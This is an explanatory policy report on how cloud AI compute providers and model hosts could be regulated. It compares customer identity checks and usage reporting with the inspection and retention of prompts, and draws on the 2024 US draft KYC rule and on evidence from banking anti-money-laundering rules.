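# Regulating Cloud AI Providers: Customer Accounts or Inference Content

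## What cloud AI providers do and what they can see

Cloud AI providers supply artificial intelligence, or the computing power it needs, over the internet. Some rent out the specialised chips that AI models run on. Others run the models on their own machines and charge customers for the answers. A large data centre costs so much to build that even AI developers often rent computing power, as do many banks, hospitals and software firms that want to use AI.

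Some customers use these services to cause harm, such as by breaking into computer networks. The law could require providers to know who their customers are and to monitor account activity. It could go further and require them to inspect what customers send to a model and what they get back. Lawmakers have to decide which of these duties to impose, on which kind of company, and how much loss of privacy to accept for everyone else.

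### The layers of the business

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the long computation that sets those numbers, and inference is running the finished model to answer a request. A developer trains a leading model once, on thousands or tens of thousands of chips in one place, while inference happens with every request. Rules on AI computing have so far concentrated on training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none attaches a duty to inference. Yet a model can do more when it spends longer on a problem or attempts it many times, so part of a system's capability now comes from inference.

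Several kinds of company stand between the chips and the user. The data-centre owner supplies the building, power and cooling. The compute provider rents out computing power on which customers run their own software, a service that US rules call infrastructure as a service (IaaS). *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers act as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators. Its definition of compute providers includes firms that use their own chips internally, so that an AI company cannot avoid the rules by saying it is not a customer, but excludes services that sell access to a ready-made model.

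A model host runs a model on its own systems and sells access to it, usually through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The host may also be the model's developer, as when OpenAI or Anthropic sells its own model directly. An application company builds a product, such as a coding assistant or a tool for searching contracts, on a model that another company runs, and it has its own users.

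One firm often holds several of these roles. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out chips and hosts other companies' models through its Bedrock service. Google does both and also develops the Gemini models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, customers can buy Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

A model's brand therefore does not reliably show who holds the prompts. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to its Fable models on Bedrock, but AWS stores the text and may review it. AWS's *Data retention* states that Anthropic does not receive the text.

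### Identity, usage and content

These companies hold three kinds of information. Identity and payment records cover names, addresses, contact details, bank cards and invoices. Usage data show how much computing a customer does and what kind. Content consists of prompts, files and outputs, plus training data and model weights on rented machines.

Compute providers and model hosts collect different usage data. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), compute providers already record the hardware configuration, chip-hours, network layout, power draw and bandwidth of each job for their own commercial purposes. Ansari found that four model hosts, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, all meter each request in tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) and can trace requests to an authenticated account.

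The companies sort their data similarly, but into broader categories. Google Cloud groups account details, payments, settings and technical records as "Service Data". It keeps most types for up to 180 days and payment records typically for at least five years. It classes the data customers submit for processing as "Customer Data", which is covered by different terms.

An account-level obligation is a legal duty concerning who the customer is and how the account behaves, which a provider can meet without reading what the customer processes. Examples include identity checks and a duty to record how many chips a customer rented. A content-level obligation is a legal duty to inspect, filter, retain or report prompts, outputs, training data or model weights. Retention counts even if nobody opens the file, because a stored copy can leak and a court can demand it. A practical test for telling the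 two apart is whether the provider could still comply if it could not decrypt anything the customer sent.

Both terms refer to law, but much of what hosts do today is company policy that customers accept by contract. The law already imposes a content-level duty for one kind of material. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes that the company is legally required to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI keeps flagged images for that purpose even when it has promised a customer that it will keep nothing else.

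Usage data fall between identity and content, and their classification is disputed. Heim and colleagues call the technical records that compute providers hold "non-confidential". *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a study of US constitutional law, likewise separates objective figures such as processing power and training time from the customer's data, and finds much weaker objections to reporting the figures. But Lu also gives an example of how a reporting rule can extend from the figures to the data. A draft rule from the US Commerce Department in January 2024 called for compute providers to report certain training runs by foreign customers, based partly on what the resulting model would be able to do. The draft left open how to determine those capabilities, which can't be done from chip-hours alone.

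How much a provider can learn about a user also depends on how detailed its records are. A monthly total for a cluster of chips reveals little about any individual, but a time-stamped record of every request from a named account shows when a person works and how often they return to a task. Ansari similarly argues that monitoring each query affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring each training run.

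Some records are hard to classify as account data or content. OpenAI defines "system data" as account data, metadata and usage data that contain no customer content. It includes the templates that customers write to fix the format of an answer, yet a template with a field for tumour stage reveals a good deal about the customer's work. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may also hold the results of classifiers, programs that sort prompts by risk. A result may be only a category and a score, but software has to read the prompt to generate it, so a duty to produce it is a content-level duty.

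### One customer, two providers

Brackwater, an invented company, has twelve employees who look for security flaws in software at the request of the firms that wrote it. Its prompts contain clients' unpublished source code. A stranger reading them could easily mistake the work for preparation for an attack.

Brackwater first rents sixteen chips for thirty days and installs gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, meaning one that anyone can download and run. The compute provider knows who pays, from which internet addresses the staff sign in, which chips they use and for how long. It can also work out the total amount of computing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula, which comes from Heim and colleagues:

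Total operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and Brackwater runs it at 40 percent of that speed, the month's total is about 1.7 × 10^22 operations. The provider can calculate this without seeing the clients' code. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably also use such records to tell large-scale training from large-scale inference. To learn finer details, such as what data a customer trained on, the provider would need access to the customer's code and data.

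Whether the provider could look inside the machines depends on how it built them. AWS states that no person or system can log in to the hosts of its current design, called Nitro, or read a customer's memory or encrypted disks. AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company as extending this claim to data that customers send to rented AI chips. AWS also says that, unlike Nitro, typical commercial hypervisors, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers, give administrators full access, though here it is describing its rivals' technology. If a provider uses a conventional hypervisor, Brackwater may be relying on a contract and the restraint of the staff.

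It would therefore be awkward to require compute providers to monitor content. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that monitoring customers who rent hardware to run their own inference might require advances in confidential computing, and that even then it would probably not be legally and commercially viable at the necessary scale.

If Brackwater gives up the chips and sends the same prompts to a model host, the host receives the source code in readable form, because in an ordinary service the model has to run on readable text. The host also receives the identity and payment records and a token count for every request.

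How much of a customer's traffic is kept after the model responds depends on the host and the model. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its own API for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. For AWS's Bedrock service, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for storing all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, but only flagged traffic to most OpenAI models. It exempts gpt-oss-120b, the model that Brackwater had been running for itself, from this storage. AWS may still run automated abuse checks on traffic to any of these models.

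If Brackwater later turns its method into a product and sells subscriptions, it becomes an application company. Brackwater knows who its hundreds of users are, but the host may see only one busy account.

### What customers can close off

Customers have three main ways to limit what a provider sees. With all three, the company that bills the customer can still see the customer's identity and payments, and it still measures usage.

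When customers hold the encryption keys, the provider cannot by itself decrypt the data it stores. Lu describes such options at Microsoft and AWS, and OpenAI also offers business customers control of their keys, according to *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. The keys protect stored data, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and the keys do not protect the data while it is decrypted.

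Confidential computing protects data while it is being processed. The hardware isolates the customer's work and encrypts the memory it uses, so the cloud operator cannot read it. Attestation also gives the customer cryptographic proof that, in the words of AWS, "only trusted software, drivers, and boot processes" are running. Compute providers already sell this, but model hosts have been slower to offer it. In documentation from May 2026, Ansari found no confidential inference in the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or AWS, and attributed the gap to product decisions because the underlying technology was available.

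Zero data retention is a contract term under which a host does not store prompts and outputs after answering. The host still processes them, and automated safety checks still run. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw the term from a particular customer, with written notice, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read flagged content.

The table shows what happens to content in each case.

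| Arrangement | Compute provider | Model host |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Depends on the design: AWS says its operators have no access; administrators of a conventional hypervisor may have full access | Processes readable prompts and outputs; often stores them, commonly for up to 30 days |
| Customer-held keys | Cannot read stored files; access to memory is as in the default case | Processes readable text; cannot open stored copies without the customer's key |
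| Confidential computing | Cannot read data in memory during processing | Could not read the text, but the four hosts in Ansari's survey did not offer this through their APIs in May 2026 |
| Zero data retention | Makes little difference, since the customer decides what to store | Processes readable text and runs automated checks; keeps no copy afterwards, apart from images flagged as possible child abuse |

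The practice in the last row became contentious in 2026. In June, Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for its strongest models, arguing that some attacks show up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers may open what the automated systems flag.

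OpenAI chose a different remedy for the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives the company's example of a user who asks about a weakness in a firm's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Brackwater's staff might ask both questions in their routine work. Under OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, the text stays on the customer's infrastructure or under the customer's encryption keys. Software compares related conversations and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any risk it finds.

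Anthropic then announced a similar arrangement, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic, and warnings go to the customer's security team. Under both schemes, software still reads Brackwater's prompts, but the host's employees don't have to.

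## Identity checks on cloud customers

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which banks have long followed, require a business to verify its customers' identity, assess how risky they are and keep monitoring the relationship. A KYC rule for cloud companies would be an account-level obligation, because a provider can check who Brackwater is without reading its prompts or decrypting anything.

Cloud companies have usually asked new customers for much less information than banks do. The US Commerce Department invited comments on the subject in 2021. Respondents said that providers collected no uniform set of data but normally required an email address and a payment method, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In the same document, BIS proposed a rule that would make US compute providers verify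 their foreign customers. The rule is apparently still a draft, but detailed enough to show what each step of a check would involve.

### How a check works

The process starts when someone applies for an account, even a free trial. Under the draft, the provider would collect a foreign applicant's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the internet addresses used to reach the account. A company would also state where it is incorporated and who owns it. BIS left out national identity numbers, which it considered unnecessary and burdensome to verify. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a scheme that would cover far fewer customers but collect more information from each, including the company's directors and board members, the general purpose of the computing, and the home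 addresses and government identity numbers of key staff and owners.

Providers would first have to sort American customers from foreign ones. If the customer and all its owners are US persons, the rest of the draft does not apply to the account. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone located in the country.

When the customer is a company, the provider also has to identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. BIS would count anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the company or exercises "substantial control" over it. Suppose Brackwater is a US company owned 60 percent by its founder, 30 percent by an investor in Toronto and 10 percent by its staff. The investor is a foreign beneficial owner, so the provider must verify the investor's identity as it would a customer's. If the investor had a 20 percent stake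 and no substantial control, the investor would not count as a beneficial owner.

Providers must verify the identity of every foreign customer and foreign owner, and should do so before opening the account. They may examine documents, use other methods, or do both. Egan and Heim suggest checking the details against government registries at home and abroad. The draft requires a provider to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. If it can't, it follows written procedures for refusing the account, allowing restricted or closely monitored use while the checks continue, or closing an account that is already open. The procedures must also offer some remedy to honest customers who fail the check.

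How thorough the checks are depends on risk. BIS would have each provider assess its services, how people open accounts and what kinds of customers it has, then design its procedures to match. If a company's account looks risky and the ordinary checks fail or raise doubts, the provider would ask for more information about the people behind the company. Egan and Heim focus on warning signs in individual customers, including an entry on a US sanctions or export blacklist, strong ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, and a request for far more computing power than developers typically use for the leading models. The provider would report to the government any customer who matches a high-risk profile.

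The provider has to recheck its customer information from time to time, and customers must report any new owner. Egan and Heim would also have the provider recheck when a customer's use changes, such as when it buys much more computing than its stated project needs, or appears to be training a model after saying it would only run one.

The provider keeps the identifying information, a copy or description of any documents, and a note of how it resolved discrepancies. BIS proposed that providers keep these records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it, so that investigators could still get them if the account turned out to have hosted an attack.

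The provider would keep most of this information until investigators demanded it through legal process. Once a year, it would certify its procedures to the Commerce Department and report how many foreign customers it had failed to verify and what it planned to do about each account. BIS also asked for comments on whether cloud companies should report "red flags", meaning signs of possible hacking, much as banks must report suspicious activity.

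### The US rule and its status

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before leaving office. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules for checking cloud customers' identities. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, connect the order with the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers linked to Russia entered US government networks. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, using them for an attack and moving to new ones before investigators could obtain any records. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record identities. The Commerce Department received 21 comments in 2021, and the effort then stalled amid industry opposition.

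Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, revived the project and extended it to AI. Under the new order, US providers would have to make their foreign resellers verify customers too. Providers would also have to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. By then the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese firms could still rent the same chips through the cloud. Allison and Triolo regard the KYC plan as partly an attempt to close that gap. On 29 January 2024, BIS published its draft rule to implement both orders.

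The draft defines a foreign reseller as a foreign company that buys infrastructure from a US provider and resells it. Each reseller would need a written identification programme that met the US standard, and the US provider would have to give the department a copy within ten days of a request. A provider that knew a reseller had left problems uncorrected would have to end the relationship within 30 days. BIS could not estimate how many foreign resellers exist, because only the providers have that information.

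The reports on AI training would give the government much more information than ordinary identity checks. The full text of the proposal is in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. A provider would have 15 days to report once it knew, or had reason to know, that a deal with a foreign customer could result in a model of the relevant kind. The report would identify the customer and its owners, including their payment details and internet addresses. It would also give the training run's estimated number of operations and its start and end dates, how the customer protects the model's weights, and any security breach in the past four years that had exposed the weights.

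Providers don't hold all of this information. Allison and Triolo expected them to rely on customers to volunteer details such as their history of breaches, which a provider can't easily verify.

The report's details of how the customer trains include "the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators", a garbled phrase that could mean the type of chip or the AI model itself. Tim Fist of the think tank CNAS, whose analysis appears in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024), took it to mean the customer's model. He doubted that a French AI lab would want its American cloud company, often a direct competitor, to keep track of what it was developing.

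The draft defined the relevant models by their capabilities, so it had no workable threshold for these reports. Its only number was "at least tens of billions of parameters", and the department would publish the technical conditions later. The law firm WSGR warned that the department might receive reports on nearly every foreign party training an AI model. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended proceeding with only customer identification for the time being. Fist preferred a threshold based on the amount of computing, like the 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110, because providers can measure it before training is finished.

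The draft would also have let the department use "special measures" to shut customers out. If a foreign person had repeatedly used or resold US services for hacking, the department could have banned that person from holding accounts or attached conditions to them. It could have done the same to customers in a whole country if a significant number of people there were doing so. According to AGORA, providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, and a measure would have lapsed after 365 days unless the department extended it. A 180-day wait is very slow against a hacker who changes servers after each attack, though a measure might work against an established reseller.

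Providers could get an exemption from the identity checks by running an approved programme to detect abuse. They would look for red flags, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, and respond by watching, suspending or closing accounts. Before granting an exemption, the department would also consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and took part in an industry group for sharing data. Exempt providers would still have to report large training runs. It is unclear whether an exemption would give customers more privacy. Brackwater might have to submit fewer documents, but its provider would probably watch its account more closely.

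A violation could cost a company $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Individuals who broke the rule wilfully could go to prison for up to 20 years.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the training reports and the resellers' identity checks. The 2021 order, the basis for verifying foreign customers, stayed in place. AGORA lists the 2024 draft rule as proposed and not enacted, from a copy dated March 2025. The department has apparently neither finalised nor formally withdrawn the draft since, so it is probably best regarded as pending but dormant. The rule on remote access to AI chips that BIS (2026) announced in November 2026 is a separate measure with its own regulatory number.

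### Which customers to check

The 2024 draft would have covered every foreign customer, however small, of a US compute provider. A service counted if customers could run software they chose on it. If Brackwater were foreign, it would have had to pass the checks before renting sixteen chips to run gpt-oss-120b. It probably would not have had to pass them to send its prompts to a model host, because an API customer doesn't install anything.

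The boundary was also uncertain for proxy services, content delivery networks and services that translate domain names into internet addresses, all of which BIS thought its definition covered. WSGR pointed out that customers use these services for predefined tasks, and expected the broad reading to bring smaller companies under the rule.

Egan and Heim would limit full checks to customers who buy about as much computing as it took to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. They cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million. They argue that dangerous new capabilities are most likely to emerge at the largest scale, where only a handful of companies work and all of them can afford to comply. The provider would keep a running total of each customer's computing use, set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off any customer who reached it without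 completing the checks.

If the threshold is 10^26 operations and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as Brackwater's do, a customer running 20,000 chips continuously would trigger the warnings after about 72 and 116 days and reach the threshold after 145. Brackwater, with its sixteen chips, would need almost 500 years.

Any fixed computing threshold will become outdated. Egan and Heim expected better training methods to produce the same capabilities with less computing, which would call for a lower threshold, while stronger defences in society might justify a higher one. They wanted the government to review the threshold regularly with industry. They also suggested combining their scheme with the one in the 2021 order, so that all infrastructure customers would face a light check and the largest a thorough one.

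A threshold based on training misses a lot. Egan and Heim leave out inference, and they acknowledge that some smaller, specialised models already raise concerns about chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Someone who downloads a capable model and runs it on a few rented chips would stay far below the threshold.

Microsoft's white paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) partly fills this gap. It keeps the scale test and adds one for capability. Providers would identify anyone obtaining "frontier-scale compute or elevated access to high-risk capabilities", find out who ultimately controls that access, and check later activity for signs of a compromised account, evasion or serious misuse. The checks would apply at several points in the AI supply chain, so they would presumably cover model hosts as well as compute providers.

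The addition would matter to Brackwater, which might test its clients' software by asking a host for a version of a model that helps with hacking tasks the ordinary version refuses. The computing could cost a few dollars, and the request would go unnoticed under Egan and Heim's scheme. Under Microsoft's, the host would probably have to identify Brackwater and its owners before agreeing. The paper's executive summary puts no figure on "frontier-scale" and does not define "elevated access", and the number of customers affected depends heavily on both.

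Watching for "serious misuse" also goes beyond checking identity. A compute provider could look for it in usage data, such as a sudden jump in chip-hours. A model host could not easily tell an attack from a security test by token counts, and might have to analyse the prompts. The KYC duty would then become a content-level obligation. Lawmakers who adopt Microsoft's approach could prevent this by specifying which records a provider has to examine.

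### Cost and competition

BIS estimated that its draft would cost US companies a total of between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because BIS did not know how many firms resell cloud services. The low figure assumes 25 providers. The high figure adds all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, though BIS acknowledged that most of them probably don't sell cloud infrastructure.

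Checking each new customer takes about twenty minutes and costs $39, so this expense grows with the number of new customers. Keeping the written programme up to date could cost each firm nearly $40,000 a year regardless of how many customers it has, which would burden a provider with ten employees far more than Amazon. The high estimate assumes 1,000 new foreign accounts per firm each year, which looks far too low for the largest cloud providers.

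BIS's partial answer for small firms was to let US resellers adopt the programme of the provider they buy from. Egan and Heim's threshold avoids most of the problem, since only companies able to sell computing on a very large scale would have to run full checks. Microsoft has supported KYC since 2023, but that doesn't show that a broad scheme would be cheap, because Microsoft can bear fixed costs that would strain a smaller competitor.

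Some providers will need ownership information in any case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that licensing under the November export rule depends partly on where a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered.

Customers might also respond by leaving. ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposals would be ineffective and make American clouds less competitive. In *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, the law firm Akin Gump reports a similar warning from industry that honest AI developers would have a reason to switch to non-US providers.

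In 2024, cloud customers had few alternatives to the large American providers. Allison and Triolo estimated that AWS, Microsoft and Google together held about two-thirds of the world market for rented infrastructure, though Chinese companies were already competing with them in some countries. Egan and Heim thought that the United States could introduce identity checks alone, but that customers who cared about privacy would gradually move to less regulated countries. They recommended early agreements with countries that host many data centres. Microsoft similarly calls for a common international baseline, including shared triggers for enhanced checks and minimum standards for verifying owners.

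Allies may object to a scheme run from Washington. Allison and Triolo describe a report to President Macron in which French AI experts warned that the American plans endangered privacy and trade secrets and could reinforce US dominance. They suggest that AI developers report to their own governments, which would then share selected information with each other. This would take longer to negotiate, but customers would have less reason to change providers, because they would face similar checks in each participating country.

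When a suspicious customer switches to a foreign cloud, the original provider can no longer observe the account or cut it off. Fist, in Welch, therefore thought that keeping such customers may be better than banning them if they could easily switch to a foreign cloud.

### The privacy of identity records

ITIF also warned that creating and sharing customer information would put customers' privacy at risk. Beyond identity details, the 2024 draft would have required the places from which a foreign customer will use the service and the IP address, date and time of each sign-in, according to the list AGORA reproduces. These records would show when and where Brackwater's staff work, which would help an attacker impersonate an employee.

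The draft restricted access to the records to employees who needed them and required providers to use encryption or similar safeguards. It generally barred providers from sharing the records with outsiders, although they could exchange threat information with one another. Providers could also keep a description of an identity document instead of a copy, so they would not have to store passport scans.

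Lawmakers could reduce the risk further by dropping the sign-in log for customers who give no cause for concern, or by raising the threshold so that fewer people have to submit records. The main privacy advantage of KYC over content inspection is that even a complete leak of the identity files would not expose the source code of Brackwater's clients.

### Evasion

Some commenters told BIS in 2021 that identity rules would fail because hackers know how to get around them. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how much computing the customer needs.

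As Fist pointed out, a customer who can afford to train a frontier model can also afford false papers and shell companies. Ownership checks address shell companies directly, but they depend on reliable ownership information. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US system for reporting beneficial owners, due to begin in January 2024, would help. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. The exemption would have weakened the 2024 draft in particular, because a shell company that appears to be American and to have American owners avoids the remaining checks.

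The small number of customers who want thousands of advanced chips makes up for some of this, since it is much easier to examine a few dozen companies closely than to verify millions of accounts. These customers usually have to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider has time and reason to ask questions. Egan and Heim also suggest that government investigators carry out spot checks.

A customer might instead split an order among several accounts to stay below the threshold, as some bank customers did with cash once banks had to report large transactions. A provider can look for accounts that belong to the same customer, and many probably do so already to enforce their terms. If the customer spreads the order over several providers, the providers would have to compare records to detect it, which could breach US antitrust law. Egan and Heim point to private set intersection, a cryptographic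 technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

Splitting an order among several providers also makes training harder, because developers need large numbers of chips joined by fast connections. Inference is less affected because separate copies of a model can run on separate machines, so a hacker who uses an open-weight model loses little by renting a few chips from each provider. The difficulty of splitting up training supports Egan and Heim's threshold, but it gives little protection against misuse of a finished model.

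Stolen identities are also easier to use for small orders. Someone with another person's genuine documents may pass verification, and the sales department won't call a customer who rents only two chips. The provider is most likely to notice through continued review after sign-up, perhaps when someone signs in from an unexpected country or the victim complains. The 2024 draft listed notices from victims of identity theft among the possible red flags.

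With resellers, the provider may never deal with the user. BIS's draft would have made the US provider responsible for its foreign resellers' checks, which works only if the provider finds out when a reseller neglects them. The draft also didn't cover application companies. If Brackwater sells subscriptions to its security tool, the subscribers can't run their own software on the rented machines, so Brackwater is not a reseller and nobody has to verify them. Microsoft's proposal for checks at several points in the supply chain could cover these subscribers, but Brackwater, with twelve employees, might then have to run a KYC programme.

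## What identity rules have achieved in banking, hosting and domain names

Banks have had to check their customers' identities for decades, so their record is the best available evidence of what a similar rule might achieve in the cloud. India has applied identity rules to hosting companies since 2022, and the EU has adopted them for domain names, but researchers have measured the effects much less in those fields than in banking.

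### What banks report and who reads it

The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, with its later amendments, imposes KYC duties on banks and makes them report to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting duty until 1985, and few banks complied before then. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston that year led to a sharp rise in reports, but customers also became more evasive.

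Banks file two main kinds of report. They file a currency transaction report almost automatically when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. They file a suspicious activity report when they judge that a transaction may involve a crime. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks, casinos and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022. They also filed 21.5 million cash reports.

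It is unclear how many of the suspicious activity reports are useful. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether the reports are useful, so FinCEN can't tell banks which kinds to send more of.

The evidence on cash reports is better. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) examined the access records of FinCEN's online portal. Police and other investigators had used the portal to open about 5.4 percent of the roughly 167 million cash reports that businesses filed between 2014 and 2023. Some federal agencies download the reports into their own systems, where the portal doesn't record their use, so GAO also obtained records from five of those agencies. In 2023, investigators opened less than 3 percent of the reports from the previous ten years, counting both sets of records.

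Part of the waste comes from the threshold, which the Treasury set at $10,000 in 1972 and has never adjusted for inflation. Adjusting it would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. The higher figure would have eliminated at least 90 percent of the reports each year. A fixed spending threshold for cloud customers could have the same problem if ordinary businesses start to spend more on AI.

An unread report may still prove useful, since a bank can't know which of its customers the police will investigate in five years. FinCEN's strongest figures come from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. In 2025, 11.7 percent of the investigations they opened began with a report from a bank or other business, usually one about suspicious activity. In 88.6 percent, the main suspect appeared in at least one report. The smaller figure is better evidence that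 reports uncover crimes, because a shopkeeper who deposits a lot of cash will generate reports even without evading tax.

FinCEN also counts 2,795 people convicted in FBI cases linked to the reports, but does not estimate how many would have escaped conviction without them. In its survey of people who search the database, 90 percent of respondents said the reports helped them identify new leads. FinCEN cautions that the survey's low response rate may limit its usefulness.

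Investigators can also give banks a name and ask whether that person or organisation has an account. In 2025 they sent 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and organisations, and banks returned 64,259 matches. This is the part of the banking system that most resembles the 2024 US draft rule for cloud providers, which would have left most identity records with the provider until investigators asked for them. Searching by name works only if the names on the accounts are genuine, but it doesn't require banks to guess which customers are criminals.

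### How much criminal money the rules stop

A widely quoted estimate suggests that the rules stop very little. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the researcher Ronald Pol's estimates that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1 percent, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* estimates that criminals keep up to 99.95 percent of the proceeds. Egan and Heim cite a similar estimate of compliance costs, $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022, of which US institutions paid $40.7 billion.

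The $3 trillion figure is an extrapolation, because most criminal income goes unreported, and it could be badly wrong. Even if the true total were a tenth as large, authorities would still be intercepting only 1 percent of it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards for these rules, has found that more than 80 percent of jurisdictions achieve only low or moderate effectiveness in recovering criminal assets.

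It is harder to work out how much of the interception, or of any fall in crime, is due to the banks. Police may find cash in a raid without a bank's help, and a bank's report may lead to a conviction without recovering any money. The ideal comparison would be with a similar country that had no such rules, but most countries follow FATF's standards. Levi's *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences* (2020) discusses the difficulty of measuring these effects.

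Defenders of the system reply that interception is the wrong measure, because the rules also make crime more expensive. The blog post *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (Moneyness, 2023) illustrates this with a study of six operations that smuggled drug money from the Netherlands to Colombia. Dutch police had arrested the coordinators between 2003 and 2011 and seized their financial records. A typical shipment was €300,000. The smugglers paid about 3 percent to exchange small notes for €500 notes, another 2 to 3 percent to the courier, and 0.5 percent for air tickets. Total costs, including brokers' profits, occasional lost shipments and other expenses, were between 10 and 15 percent.

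To move €300,000, the traffickers were paying €30,000 to €45,000, while an honest business would have paid about €1,500, or 0.5 percent, for a bank transfer. This extra cost would not appear in statistics on seized money.

Readers of the blog raised several objections. The six operations that the police caught may not represent the rest, and the original study called its explanation for the use of cash "highly speculative". Much of the extra cost goes to other criminals. The benefit also has to be weighed against the burden on honest customers, a point Moneyness accepts. The argument shows that an interception rate of 0.1 percent is compatible with useful deterrence, but it can't show that the deterrence is worth $300 billion a year.

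Deterrence also depends on banks treating risky customers differently. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, tested this by setting up a variety of shell companies and sending thousands of emails to all the world's internationally connected banks, asking for accounts. Some of the companies had signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. International standards require banks to examine the risky ones more closely, but the banks barely distinguished between the two groups, if at all, in how often they replied, offered their services or properly identified the owners. The amount of money on offer made little difference either.

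The experiment tested responses to emails, so some of the banks might still have rejected the risky companies before opening an account. The researchers suggest that banks may have been following routines. Cloud companies could easily fall into routines too, since the 2024 US draft would also have let each provider design its checks according to risk. An inspector could test a provider's checks by copying the experiment and applying for accounts under invented identities, which would reveal more than reading the provider's written procedures.

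Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, call the US system "complicated, expensive" and apparently far from effective, though they acknowledge that its effectiveness is hard to measure. They propose principles for improving it, which seems a fair response to evidence that is much stronger on the system's costs than on its benefits.

### Costs and refused customers

A GAO study of eleven US banks found that verifying customers' identities made up an average of 29 percent of their 2018 costs of complying with the rules, and reporting suspicious and other activity made up 28 percent. A cloud rule that required identity checks but not routine reports could avoid a large part of this cost, along with the many reports that go unread.

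Identity rules also lead banks to turn away some honest customers, a practice known as de-risking. Regulators may impose heavy penalties on a bank that accepts a criminal (FinCEN's civil penalties exceeded $1.3 billion in 2025), but the bank usually loses only a small profit if it refuses an honest customer. As a result, charities working in war zones and companies that send migrants' money home have often lost their accounts. *Evaluating the Impact of AML/CFT Regulations* (2016) recommends that regulators reduce the "price of regulatory risk" attached to such customers, so that banks have less reason to drop them.

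Brackwater could have the same problem with a cloud provider. Suppose the provider earns $2,000 a year from the company and sees a 1 in 10,000 chance that an account like this one will lead to a $50 million penalty. The expected loss is $5,000, so the provider would do better to refuse the account, even though Brackwater is almost certainly honest. With a penalty of $250,000, the basic maximum in the 2024 draft, the expected loss falls to $25 and the provider has good reason to keep the customer. Lawmakers therefore face a tradeoff, because larger penalties make providers take the checks more seriously but also make them more likely to drop small customers in unusual lines of work.

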